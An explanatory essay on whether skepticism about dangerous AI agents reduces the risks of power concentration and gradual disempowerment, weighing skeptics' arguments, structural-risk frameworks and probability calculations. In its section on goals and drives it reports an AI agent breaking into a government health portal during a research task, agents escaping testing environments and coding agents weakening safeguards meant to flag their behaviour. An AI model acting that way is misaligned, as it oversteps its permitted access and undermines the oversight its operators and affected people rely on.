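# Whether doubts about dangerous AI agents lower the risk of concentrated power and human disempowerment

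## Dangerous agents, structural risk and the doubts about today's AI

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where those dangers come from. Some fear AI systems that pursue goals against the wishes of the people who built them. Others fear that systems working exactly as intended may let a few owners gain control over everyone else, or may cause people in general to lose their say over the economy, culture and the state. Some critics doubt that today's methods of building AI can produce the first kind of system. If they are right, it is a separate question whether there is also less reason to worry about the social dangers.

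The critics may convince a reader that a chatbot will never plot against anyone, because it produces text only when somebody types to it. That leaves the question of whether the reader should also stop worrying that a handful of companies own the chatbots. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a market count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

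On its face, her conclusion about plotting has no bearing on the 88%, because a technology can shift power without planning to. The printing press helped to move power from the church towards city merchants, as Rose Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for people choosing a career. But the reasons behind the conclusion about plotting may also be reasons to think chatbots are weak, and a weak tool gives its owner little power. So whether the conclusion affects the 88% depends on what those reasons are.

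### What a language model is, and what makes it an agent

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A large language model takes in text and calculates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. By repeating that step, it produces a sentence, an essay or a computer program. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights, first so that the model's predictions come closer to real text, and later so that its answers are more useful or its solutions to set problems are more often correct.

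A model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as a search or some code to run, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next instruction. This continues until the model finishes the task or somebody stops it. In 2026 developers offer their models in both forms, so the description of AI as a machine that waits for someone to type no longer fits everything they sell.

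The woman may still be right about plotting. A dangerous agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and could cause great harm against its makers' and users' wishes, and an agent that books flights need not be one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list several conditions for a catastrophe that an AI system causes by acting on its own. Besides capability and autonomy, these include access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Paradigm skepticism is the view that current methods, mainly large language models trained at scale, will not yield dangerous general agents. Even if this view is right, people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, as Sienicki and Sienicki also point out.

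Some skeptics emphasize that developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers set during training, when training ends. The model can still use the current conversation, or notes that software saves and feeds back to it, but its weights stay the same from one user to the next. Such a model lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Engineers can train it further on new material, but it then tends to get worse at the old, a problem called forgetting. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem at Bosch, where models that predict machine failures had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Those are specialized industrial models, so it is unclear how well the same methods would work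 for a large language model.

Fixed weights don't ease the woman's worry about owners, because they are easy to copy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Whoever holds the weights decides who may use the copies, unless the developer releases an open-weight model, which lets anyone download and run the trained parameters.

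### Accidents, misuse and structure

Analysts used to sort the harms of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found this too narrow and added a third category, structural risk. In their scheme, an accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is harm caused by a person using a system unethically, as when someone forges a realistic video to disrupt politics.

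Structural risk comes from how a technology changes incentives, competition and dependence in society, and it can arise without a malfunction or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways in 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, the railways contributed to its outbreak because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The railways were working as designed, and nobody was misusing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. They also give an example from AI. If better data processing let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state would fear losing its ability to strike back after an attack and come under pressure to escalate early in a crisis. That could lead to a nuclear war without any AI system firing a weapon.

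Although people make every decision in these stories, Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse by asking what one would have to change. One would reduce misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or denying that person access, and accidents by making an engineer more careful or competent. A structural risk stays roughly the same after any one person changes course, because everyone else still faces the same pressure. A government that held back its trains in 1914 while its neighbors mobilized would have risked losing the war, however peaceful its ministers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that when studying an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

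Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that "structural" suggests that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test but differs from it, as their own account of a fatal crash shows. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. One can blame those engineers and still think that others in their place would have done much the same.

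Real cases fall under more than one heading, so the headings are more useful for working out what to ask about a harm than for classifying it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use a newer division into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals other than the ones people intended) and systemic risk. They concede that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks documented by other researchers do not fit cleanly into one category.

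Even so, they show how much of the risk paradigm skepticism addresses. A dangerous agent acts against its makers' wishes, so the 2019 scheme counts it as a kind of accident, and Grey and Segerie would call it misalignment. If skeptics are right about such agents, they have ruled out only part of one category. Other accidents, such as car crashes, would remain, as would misuse, such as forgery. Two of the structural harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe name also don't involve a dangerous agent. One is monopoly, where AI favors big companies through increasing returns to scale. The other is the displacement of labor, where AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital.

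### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) disputes the view that monopolies and job losses, however bad, are ordinary problems, unlike a scheming AI that could end the world. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the paper describes two routes to such an outcome.

Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by an artificial superintelligence, a system with more than human abilities. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Its makers give it the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible, and it eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. This scenario requires an agent with a goal and the power to overcome all resistance, so paradigm skepticism,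 if correct, largely rules it out.

According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken the systems that would normally absorb a shock, such as markets, democratic institutions and social trust. Eventually some event, perhaps a modest one, triggers a collapse from which there is no recovery. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total does the damage. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, society faces four problems, any one of which it might survive: forged media have made rational public discussion nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, states watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

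Accumulative risk differs from structural risk because Kasirzadeh's distinction concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concerns what causes it. Her scenario includes plenty of misuse, such as bioterrorism, as well as networks of hijacked devices with "agentic abilities" that attack power grids. A skeptic about agents could fairly remove the hijacked devices, but the surveillance and unemployment would remain. Someone who doubts that AI will become much more capable might have a stronger objection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption, and doubting only that AI has goals doesn't challenge that assumption.

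### Power concentration and gradual disempowerment

Power concentration is a lasting shift of economic, political or military control to a few people, firms or states, and it comes in degrees. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), reserve "extreme" for cases in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses that power to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those figures are relevant to who could acquire power, but they don't show that anyone has disempowered a majority, let alone permanently.

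This definition does not require the AI to want anything. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, attributes the advantage to those with "access to or ownership of powerful AI systems". Researchers can also measure the two worries separately. *PowerBench* (2026), a test for language models, measures how much a model helps a user who is trying to shift power, and a perfectly obedient model might help the most. The test does not measure whether the model seeks power itself.

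Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people they depended on. Kulveit and colleagues, who developed the idea, argue that it could happen without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", simply because people and institutions follow their local incentives. It ends with humans no longer able to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Delegating decisions is not enough to reach that point. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They call disempowerment existential only when the loss is permanent and no realistic way back remains.

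The two dangers differ in who benefits. When power concentrates, some people gain, such as the owner of the dominant AI company, who gets her way against everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, perhaps nobody does. The same owner might end up approving whatever her AI systems recommend, because rivals who overrule theirs fall behind, until owning the company gives her very little power. 80,000 Hours makes about the same distinction but treats the two dangers as highly overlapping, since the automation that takes influence away from most people could leave a few in control or, in the extreme, no one.

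### Three answers open to a skeptic

The woman who no longer fears plots can now answer her question about the owners in three ways.

Someone who claims that chatbots have no goals can also deny the social dangers of AI, but she has to believe either that AI cannot do enough of people's work to shift power among them, or that society will adopt it too slowly for the shift to matter. Neither belief follows from her claim about goals.

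Someone who doubts that today's AI could become a dangerous agent can still accept the dangers of concentrated power and disempowerment, and hold people responsible for them. Human-driven risk is harm that people or organizations cause by using AI for their own ends, such as when a government uses it to watch its opponents, or a company that controls an essential service dictates terms to everyone who depends on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold roughly this view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranking concentrated power and similar harms well above catastrophic misalignment. On this view, it matters a great deal who owns the AI and what others can stop the owners from doing.

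Or she can accept the dangers as structural. On this view, better owners would change little, because each would face the same competitors and the same temptation to replace workers with software. She can also hold the human-driven view, blaming particular companies for some harms and the competition between them for others. But competitors feel pressure to adopt a system only if it does the work well enough, so a skeptic who gives the structural answer has to believe that AI can already do, or will eventually do, a good share of the work that now gives people their influence.

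## Working out what a doubt about agents would rule out

Someone who says she isn't worried about rogue AI may have any of three doubts. She may doubt its agency, believing that current AI lacks goals, drives or the ability to plan for itself. She may doubt its ability, believing that it cannot do much of the work people do, or cannot do it reliably. Or she may doubt the speed of change, believing that society will adopt AI slowly, whatever it can do.

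A person can hold one of these doubts without the others. She may think that AI has no will of its own and still expect it to take over half the work in an office tower. Or she may think that AI would be frightening if it worked, but that it doesn't. We need to know which doubt she has, and how well it stands up in late 2026, before drawing any conclusion about society from her lack of worry.

### Goals and drives

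One common argument about agency starts from evolution. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that animals want to survive and dominate because natural selection favored ancestors that did. They concluded that AI, which engineers design, has no such instinct unless somebody builds one in. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She writes that people seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations".

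An AI agent can break into a computer without any desires of its own, and it may well have none. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Officials said it did so during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). So the agent was working on a goal it had been given when it got into the files.

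Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials were angrier that OpenAI took months to disclose it, as Kobie describes in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions that suit and OpenAI's own report that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior.

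The Medicare case weakens the inference from "AI has no drives" to "AI will not act against people's wishes". That inference assumes that a goal supplied by a user cannot lead to the conduct people fear from a drive, and the Medicare agent is a small counterexample. The case does not prove that today's agents can cause great harm, which an agent must be able to do to count as dangerous here.

Even if the skeptic is right that agents of this kind will never be more than a nuisance, that would not limit how much work AI can do. Mitchell describes scholars who prefer to compare language models to writing, markets and bureaucracy rather than to a person, and who still expect AI to transform society, though gradually. A bureaucracy, like AI on this view, has no desires, but people still have good reason to care who runs it.

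### World models and planning

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also makes a much more demanding argument about the abilities of language models. In a 2024 interview, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* excerpts and checks, he said that an intelligent system needs to understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason and plan. He said language models can do none of these, or only in a very primitive way.

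As part of his case, LeCun compares the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a child sees. A language model trains on roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, which are words and word fragments. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, the child has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes alone, some fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concludes that most knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it, and that text contains too little information to replace this.

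The blogger who compiled the excerpts found another estimate for the optic nerve, about a tenth of LeCun's, which reduces the child's lead to a factor of five or six. The blogger adds that the amount of useful information is probably orders of magnitude lower still, since most of what a child sees is unchanged from the moment before.

LeCun illustrates planning with a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveler breaks the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then breaks the first part into reaching the street and hailing a taxi, and so on down to standing up from the chair. Nobody could plan the whole trip muscle by muscle, because too much is unknown at the start. LeCun said that nobody knows how to train a system to find the right levels of planning for itself. An inability to plan would be a reason to doubt both a system's agency and its ability, since it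 could not scheme or run a warehouse without planning.

LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each token, and the errors are independent, then the probability that it is still on track after *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one error per thousand tokens, this probability is 37% after a thousand tokens and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. He called independence a very strong assumption.

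The 2026 evidence goes against him on planning, at least for work done on a computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the figure rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, as EconoTimes reports. Such work can run to many thousands of tokens, so errors cannot be accumulating as the formula predicts. One likely reason is that an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

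OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The agents also failed at more than half of these tasks, and their success rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, these results are evidence against LeCun's 2024 claim that language models "certainly can't plan".

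LeCun has a better case on vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with vision than with text. A critic who thinks machines learn too little from looking would expect roughly this pattern. But the best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, and they take in images as well as text, so LeCun's older complaint about systems that train on language alone no longer applies to them.

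### Reliability away from the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and badly on problems further away. Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". Models did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

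In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus also argued that making models bigger was no longer producing worthwhile gains. He pointed out that scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts text, are observations that might stop holding, and that predicting text well is not the same as understanding it. His evidence included Grok 3, which used 15 times as much computing power as its predecessor but still invented an earthquake in Montana and mislabeled the parts of a bicycle. He expected the newer technique of letting models reason for longer to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate many checked answers to train on, but they can't do this for open-ended problems in the real world.

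The forecast about where models would improve has held up fairly well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier tests. Success in two of the new tasks depends on judgment that no program can check. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

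The forecast of a general stall has done badly. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recalls that in January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR put a newer model at about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the test are that long.

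Marcus's complaint about unreliability is harder to settle, because it depends on what one counts as reliable. Kelly and colleagues offer a useful measure. They sorted their questions into 136 families of four close variants and gave each model six attempts at every question. From these attempts they calculated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row.

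A single error can lower the score on this measure a lot. If a model attempts each of the four questions six times and makes one error, its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But a random draw of four of the six attempts at the question it missed leaves out the error only a third of the time, so the model's consistency score on this family is 33%.

The five best models averaged 85.8% for consistency, while at the other end one model scored only 18.6%. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each of sixteen attempts would get them all right about 61% of the time. The top five did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. An employer could tolerate clustered errors more easily than scattered ones, provided she can find out where they occur.

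Two features of the test make models look worse than they would in an ordinary office. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had gotten wrong. People also made mistakes, with individual human raters scoring 90.8% on the original question of each family using only pen and paper. Since no rater answered the same question repeatedly, nobody knows how people would have scored on consistency. The results count against leaving a model alone with a task where one mistake would be a disaster. They are much weaker evidence that models can't replace people in jobs where people also make mistakes.

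### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different explanation of why AI had not transformed more workplaces by mid-2025. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own production work, and found it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of them. A new employee is often not much use in the first months, but becomes valuable by learning how the place works and correcting her own mistakes. A model with fixed weights starts every session without the experience of earlier ones. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending her away and handing written notes to the next.

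Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made a stronger objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, when they should learn to predict what will happen in the world. They therefore have nothing to check their actions against, he said, and cannot learn from them during ordinary use. Sutton also holds that intelligence consists in achieving goals, and that predicting the next word does not count as a goal because it changes nothing outside the model.

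This last claim would turn a skeptic's doubt about agency into a doubt about ability. If intelligence requires goals and language models have none, they are not intelligent, and we would expect them to have a modest effect on society. But agents now complete a third or more of the half-day research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. Either these agents have goals in whatever sense the work requires, or a system can do the work without goals. In both cases, the skeptic can no longer infer from a lack of goals that AI will be of little use.

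Patel's own point holds up better. A task of four to eight hours fits into a single session, but an employee learns about her workplace over months, and OpenAI's figures don't measure that kind of learning. They do suggest that a worker who never learns can be worth a lot. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher, asked a hypothetical question, would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. These researchers work for the company that makes the agents, in a field that suits agents unusually well, so we shouldn't expect the same answer from nurses or site managers.

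In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls himself moderately bearish on AI in the short term and "explosively bullish in the long term". He suspects that companies' current method of training models on one checkable skill after another would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less skeptical about many of Patel's particular points, but they disagree mostly about timing. Someone who bases her doubt on Patel's views therefore has reason to expect the social dangers later, but hardly any reason to think they will never arrive.

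### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", accept that it may become very capable. Their doubt is about how advances in the laboratory come to affect society, a process that *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes as a long causal chain. Harm and benefit arise when people deploy a system, and deployment gives companies, regulators and the public many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

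Narayanan restated the view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He expects change on the scale of the industrial revolution and says that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics. He also says the framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that speeds up its own development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides evidence about that exception, by examining how much AI is accelerating research at one of the leading developers. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted a majority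 of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Even if the estimate is right, faster development doesn't by itself refute Narayanan's claim that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Evidence about adoption is patchier. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. These researchers are adopting agents very quickly, but they face the fewest obstacles, since they make and understand the product and need no regulator's permission to use it. Hospitals and courts face more obstacles. Patel would add that large companies were slow to adopt agents in 2025 because the models couldn't yet do the job. If so, the delay was partly due to the models' limited ability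 and should shrink as they improve.

If the doubt about speed is correct, it rules out being caught by surprise. Harm would come later, but it would be less likely only if people used the extra time to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do this. Someone who thinks governments will waste the extra years could agree that adoption will be slow and be no less worried.

### Striking out premises

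To find out whether a doubt counts against a danger, one can list the premises of the argument for the danger, remove those that would be false if the doubt were true, and check whether the rest still support the conclusion.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, in which better tracking of missile submarines could lead to a nuclear war, is a convenient one to practise on. Their argument has four premises.

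| Premise | Doubt about agency | Doubt about ability | Doubt about speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software can pick out a submarine from sensor data | stands | struck out, if the doubt covers such software | stands |
| One state's navy puts the software to use | stands | stands only if navies buy software that fails | delayed |
| The other state fears losing its ability to strike back | stands | may stand | may stand |
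| In a crisis, that fear pushes the other state to escalate early | stands | stands | stands |

The argument that AI could concentrate power and disempower people does not depend on the software wanting anything. Doubting that AI systems will be agents therefore removes none of the argument's premises and does not lower the risk.

Doubts about ability need more care, because LeCun, Marcus, Patel and Sutton are talking about language models, and a navy would probably hunt submarines with specialized software. A skeptic could think that language models are a dead end and still accept the first premise. To deny it, she would need a separate reason to doubt that software can analyze sonar.

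The argument may survive even if one of its premises is false. The third premise is about fear, and a government can fear a capability that its rival doesn't have. It may have believed an exaggerated brochure, or decided that assuming the brochure was wrong would be too risky. A false premise therefore defeats the argument only if the later premises depend on it. Doubts about speed need the same caution. If a navy adopts the software in 2040 instead of 2030, the second premise still comes true, only later, and the other state may become afraid before then.

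### Putting numbers on it

Striking out premises gives a yes or no, but most people hold their doubts with some degree of confidence. Probability can handle that. Let G stand for the claim that dangerous agents will exist, and S for a structural catastrophe. P(S|G) means the probability of S if G is true. Then

P(S) = P(S|G) × P(G) + P(S|not G) × P(not G)

If somebody becomes more skeptical about dangerous agents, P(G) falls. As long as the two conditional probabilities stay the same, the effect on S is

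change in P(S) = change in P(G) × [P(S|G) − P(S|not G)]

The bracket measures how much more likely a structural catastrophe is in a world with dangerous agents than in one without them. If it is close to zero, a person who completely changes her mind about dangerous agents has little reason to change her estimate of the risk of structural catastrophe.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone assigns a probability of 0.40 to dangerous agents, and that a structural catastrophe has a probability of 0.20 with them and 0.15 without. Her total probability of a structural catastrophe is 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.170. If skeptics then persuade her to lower her probability of dangerous agents to 0.05, the total becomes 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1525. Her probability of dangerous agents has fallen by seven-eighths, but her estimate of the structural risk has fallen by only about a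 tenth.

The same calculation gives a larger drop for H, the claim that AI will be able to do most paid cognitive work. If a structural catastrophe has a probability of 0.25 when H is true and 0.03 when it is false, someone who starts with P(H) = 0.6 gets a total of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.162. If Marcus and LeCun persuade her to lower P(H) to 0.2, the total falls by more than half, to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.074. The changes in belief are similar in size, 40 percentage points for H and 35 for G, but the probability of catastrophe differs by 0.22 depending on whether H is true and by only 0.05 depending on whether G is.

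Different conditional probabilities give different results, and the sum is useful mainly because people have to state theirs to calculate it. A critic might hold that dangerous agents would make every structural problem far worse, for example because companies would race to deploy them before rivals did, and so put P(S|G) at 0.50 instead of 0.20. That is a substantive disagreement about the world, which people can debate. With the critic's figure, the same fall in P(G) takes the total from 0.29 to 0.1675, so the doubt about agents does lower the structural risk a good deal.

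The calculation's weak point is that it keeps the conditional probabilities fixed, even though G and H are correlated. An AI system that could cause great harm against everyone's wishes would have to be highly capable, so most worlds with dangerous agents also have AI that can do most cognitive work. The implications of a lower P(G) therefore depend on the reason for lowering it.

In the first case, P(G) drops from 0.40 to 0.05. If it drops because AI has turned out to be weak, then most worlds without dangerous agents have weak AI, and P(S|not G) should drop too. Lowering it from 0.15 to 0.05 brings the total to 0.0575. If P(G) drops because AI does what its owners tell it, however capable it is, then the worlds without dangerous agents now include many with powerful, obedient AI, and P(S|not G) might rise. At 0.18, the total is 0.181, slightly more than before she read the skeptics. The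 same drop in P(G) can therefore cut the structural risk by two-thirds or raise it a little, depending on whether she now doubts that AI will be capable or only that it will disobey.

### Harm from mediocre AI

A doubt about ability lowers P(H) directly, but it may lower the overall risk less than a skeptic would expect. The 0.03 figure for a world in which H is false assumes that weak AI does little structural harm, and there is an economic argument that it can do quite a lot.

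In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for labor. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it. It also lowers costs, and the savings raise demand for other goods and for the workers who make them. New tasks may also appear that only people can do. Whether workers as a whole lose depends on which effects are larger. A machine that greatly lowers costs displaces people but also creates demand for workers elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but don't raise output by much.

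Suppose a shop pays a cashier $20 an hour, and a self-checkout machine does the same work for $19. If the shop buys the machine, the cashier loses $20 an hour and the shop gains $1, which creates little demand for anyone's labor. If the machine cost $4 an hour instead, the cashier would lose the same $20, but the shop would have $16 to spend or pass on in lower prices. The cheaper machine displaces no more people in this shop, and it does more to create work for them elsewhere.

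A language model that is right most of the time could easily be a technology of this kind. A company that uses one to answer complaints needs it to cost less than staff, counting the company's own losses from its mistakes. If those losses fall on customers instead, who waste time and get wrong refunds, the company may adopt a system that does the job worse than the people it replaces. Marcus's unreliable AI could be worse for these workers than the highly capable AI he doubts present methods will produce.

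So the skeptic about ability has to defend a low value for P(S|not H) as well as for P(H). If mediocre automation raises P(S|not H) from 0.03 to 0.10, her change of mind about H lowers the total risk from 0.19 to 0.13, and that final figure is nearly twice what it would be at 0.03. It is hard to say whether 0.10 is too high. Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument is about wages and employment, and badly paid workers can still vote, strike and own property.

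## Checking the doubts against power concentration

People who can still vote, strike and own property have some protection against anyone who wants to rule them. AI could help someone get around that protection in at least three ways. A government or company could use it to control the information people see. A few suppliers could gain control of the AI models and computing power that everyone else needs. Or a small group could take over a state, using AI to do the jobs that plotters have always needed other people to do.

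These routes require very different levels of AI capability. We can see which doubts lower the risk of each by removing premises, as with the missile submarines.

### Controlling what people see

DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that such refusals come from ordinary alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model behave as they intend. These methods can stop a model from describing a massacre as well as from explaining how to build a bomb.

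Controlling a model's answers gives someone power over a population only if four conditions hold. The model's owner, or a government that can give the owner orders, must be able to change the answers. Many people must rely on the model. Its answers must affect what they believe. And they must either lack another source that would correct them or not consult it. The AI only has to write fluently and recognize forbidden subjects. It needs no goals of its own, so doubts about AI agency don't weaken any of the four conditions.

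Good evidence shows that owners can change a model's answers. The most expensive way is to remove unwanted material from its training text. Developers can also train the model afterwards to refuse certain questions. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes how the state sets the limits but relies on private companies to turn them into working rules.

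The easiest way to control a model is to edit its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from his own model, Grok, that he disagreed with. Its tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to the system prompt. Some of the edits also led Grok to praise Hitler, so this kind of control is imprecise.

Doubts about AI's abilities do little to lower the risk of concentrated power, even if Marcus is right that making models bigger no longer achieves much. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model further after its initial training raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Both are likely to matter more than making the model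 larger or tailoring its arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but inaccuracy is much less of a handicap in propaganda than in accounting. However, persuading people in an experiment is easier than reaching them in ordinary life, where they have to choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

Few people get news from chatbots, so the doubt about speed has more force. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that this use is not rising in Britain or the United States. People who get news from chatbots also tend to be those who follow the news most closely, so they probably have other sources. An owner who slanted a chatbot's news today would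 reach a small audience that is more likely than most to notice the slant.

But search engines and social media companies were shaping public knowledge long before chatbots, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out. In 2026, for the first time, more people across 48 markets got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or news organizations' own sites and apps (51%), according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Software on these networks largely decides which posts each user sees. The doubt about speed does not apply to this software, because people have already adopted it. Doubts about language models do not apply either, since a system that ranks videos need not contain one.

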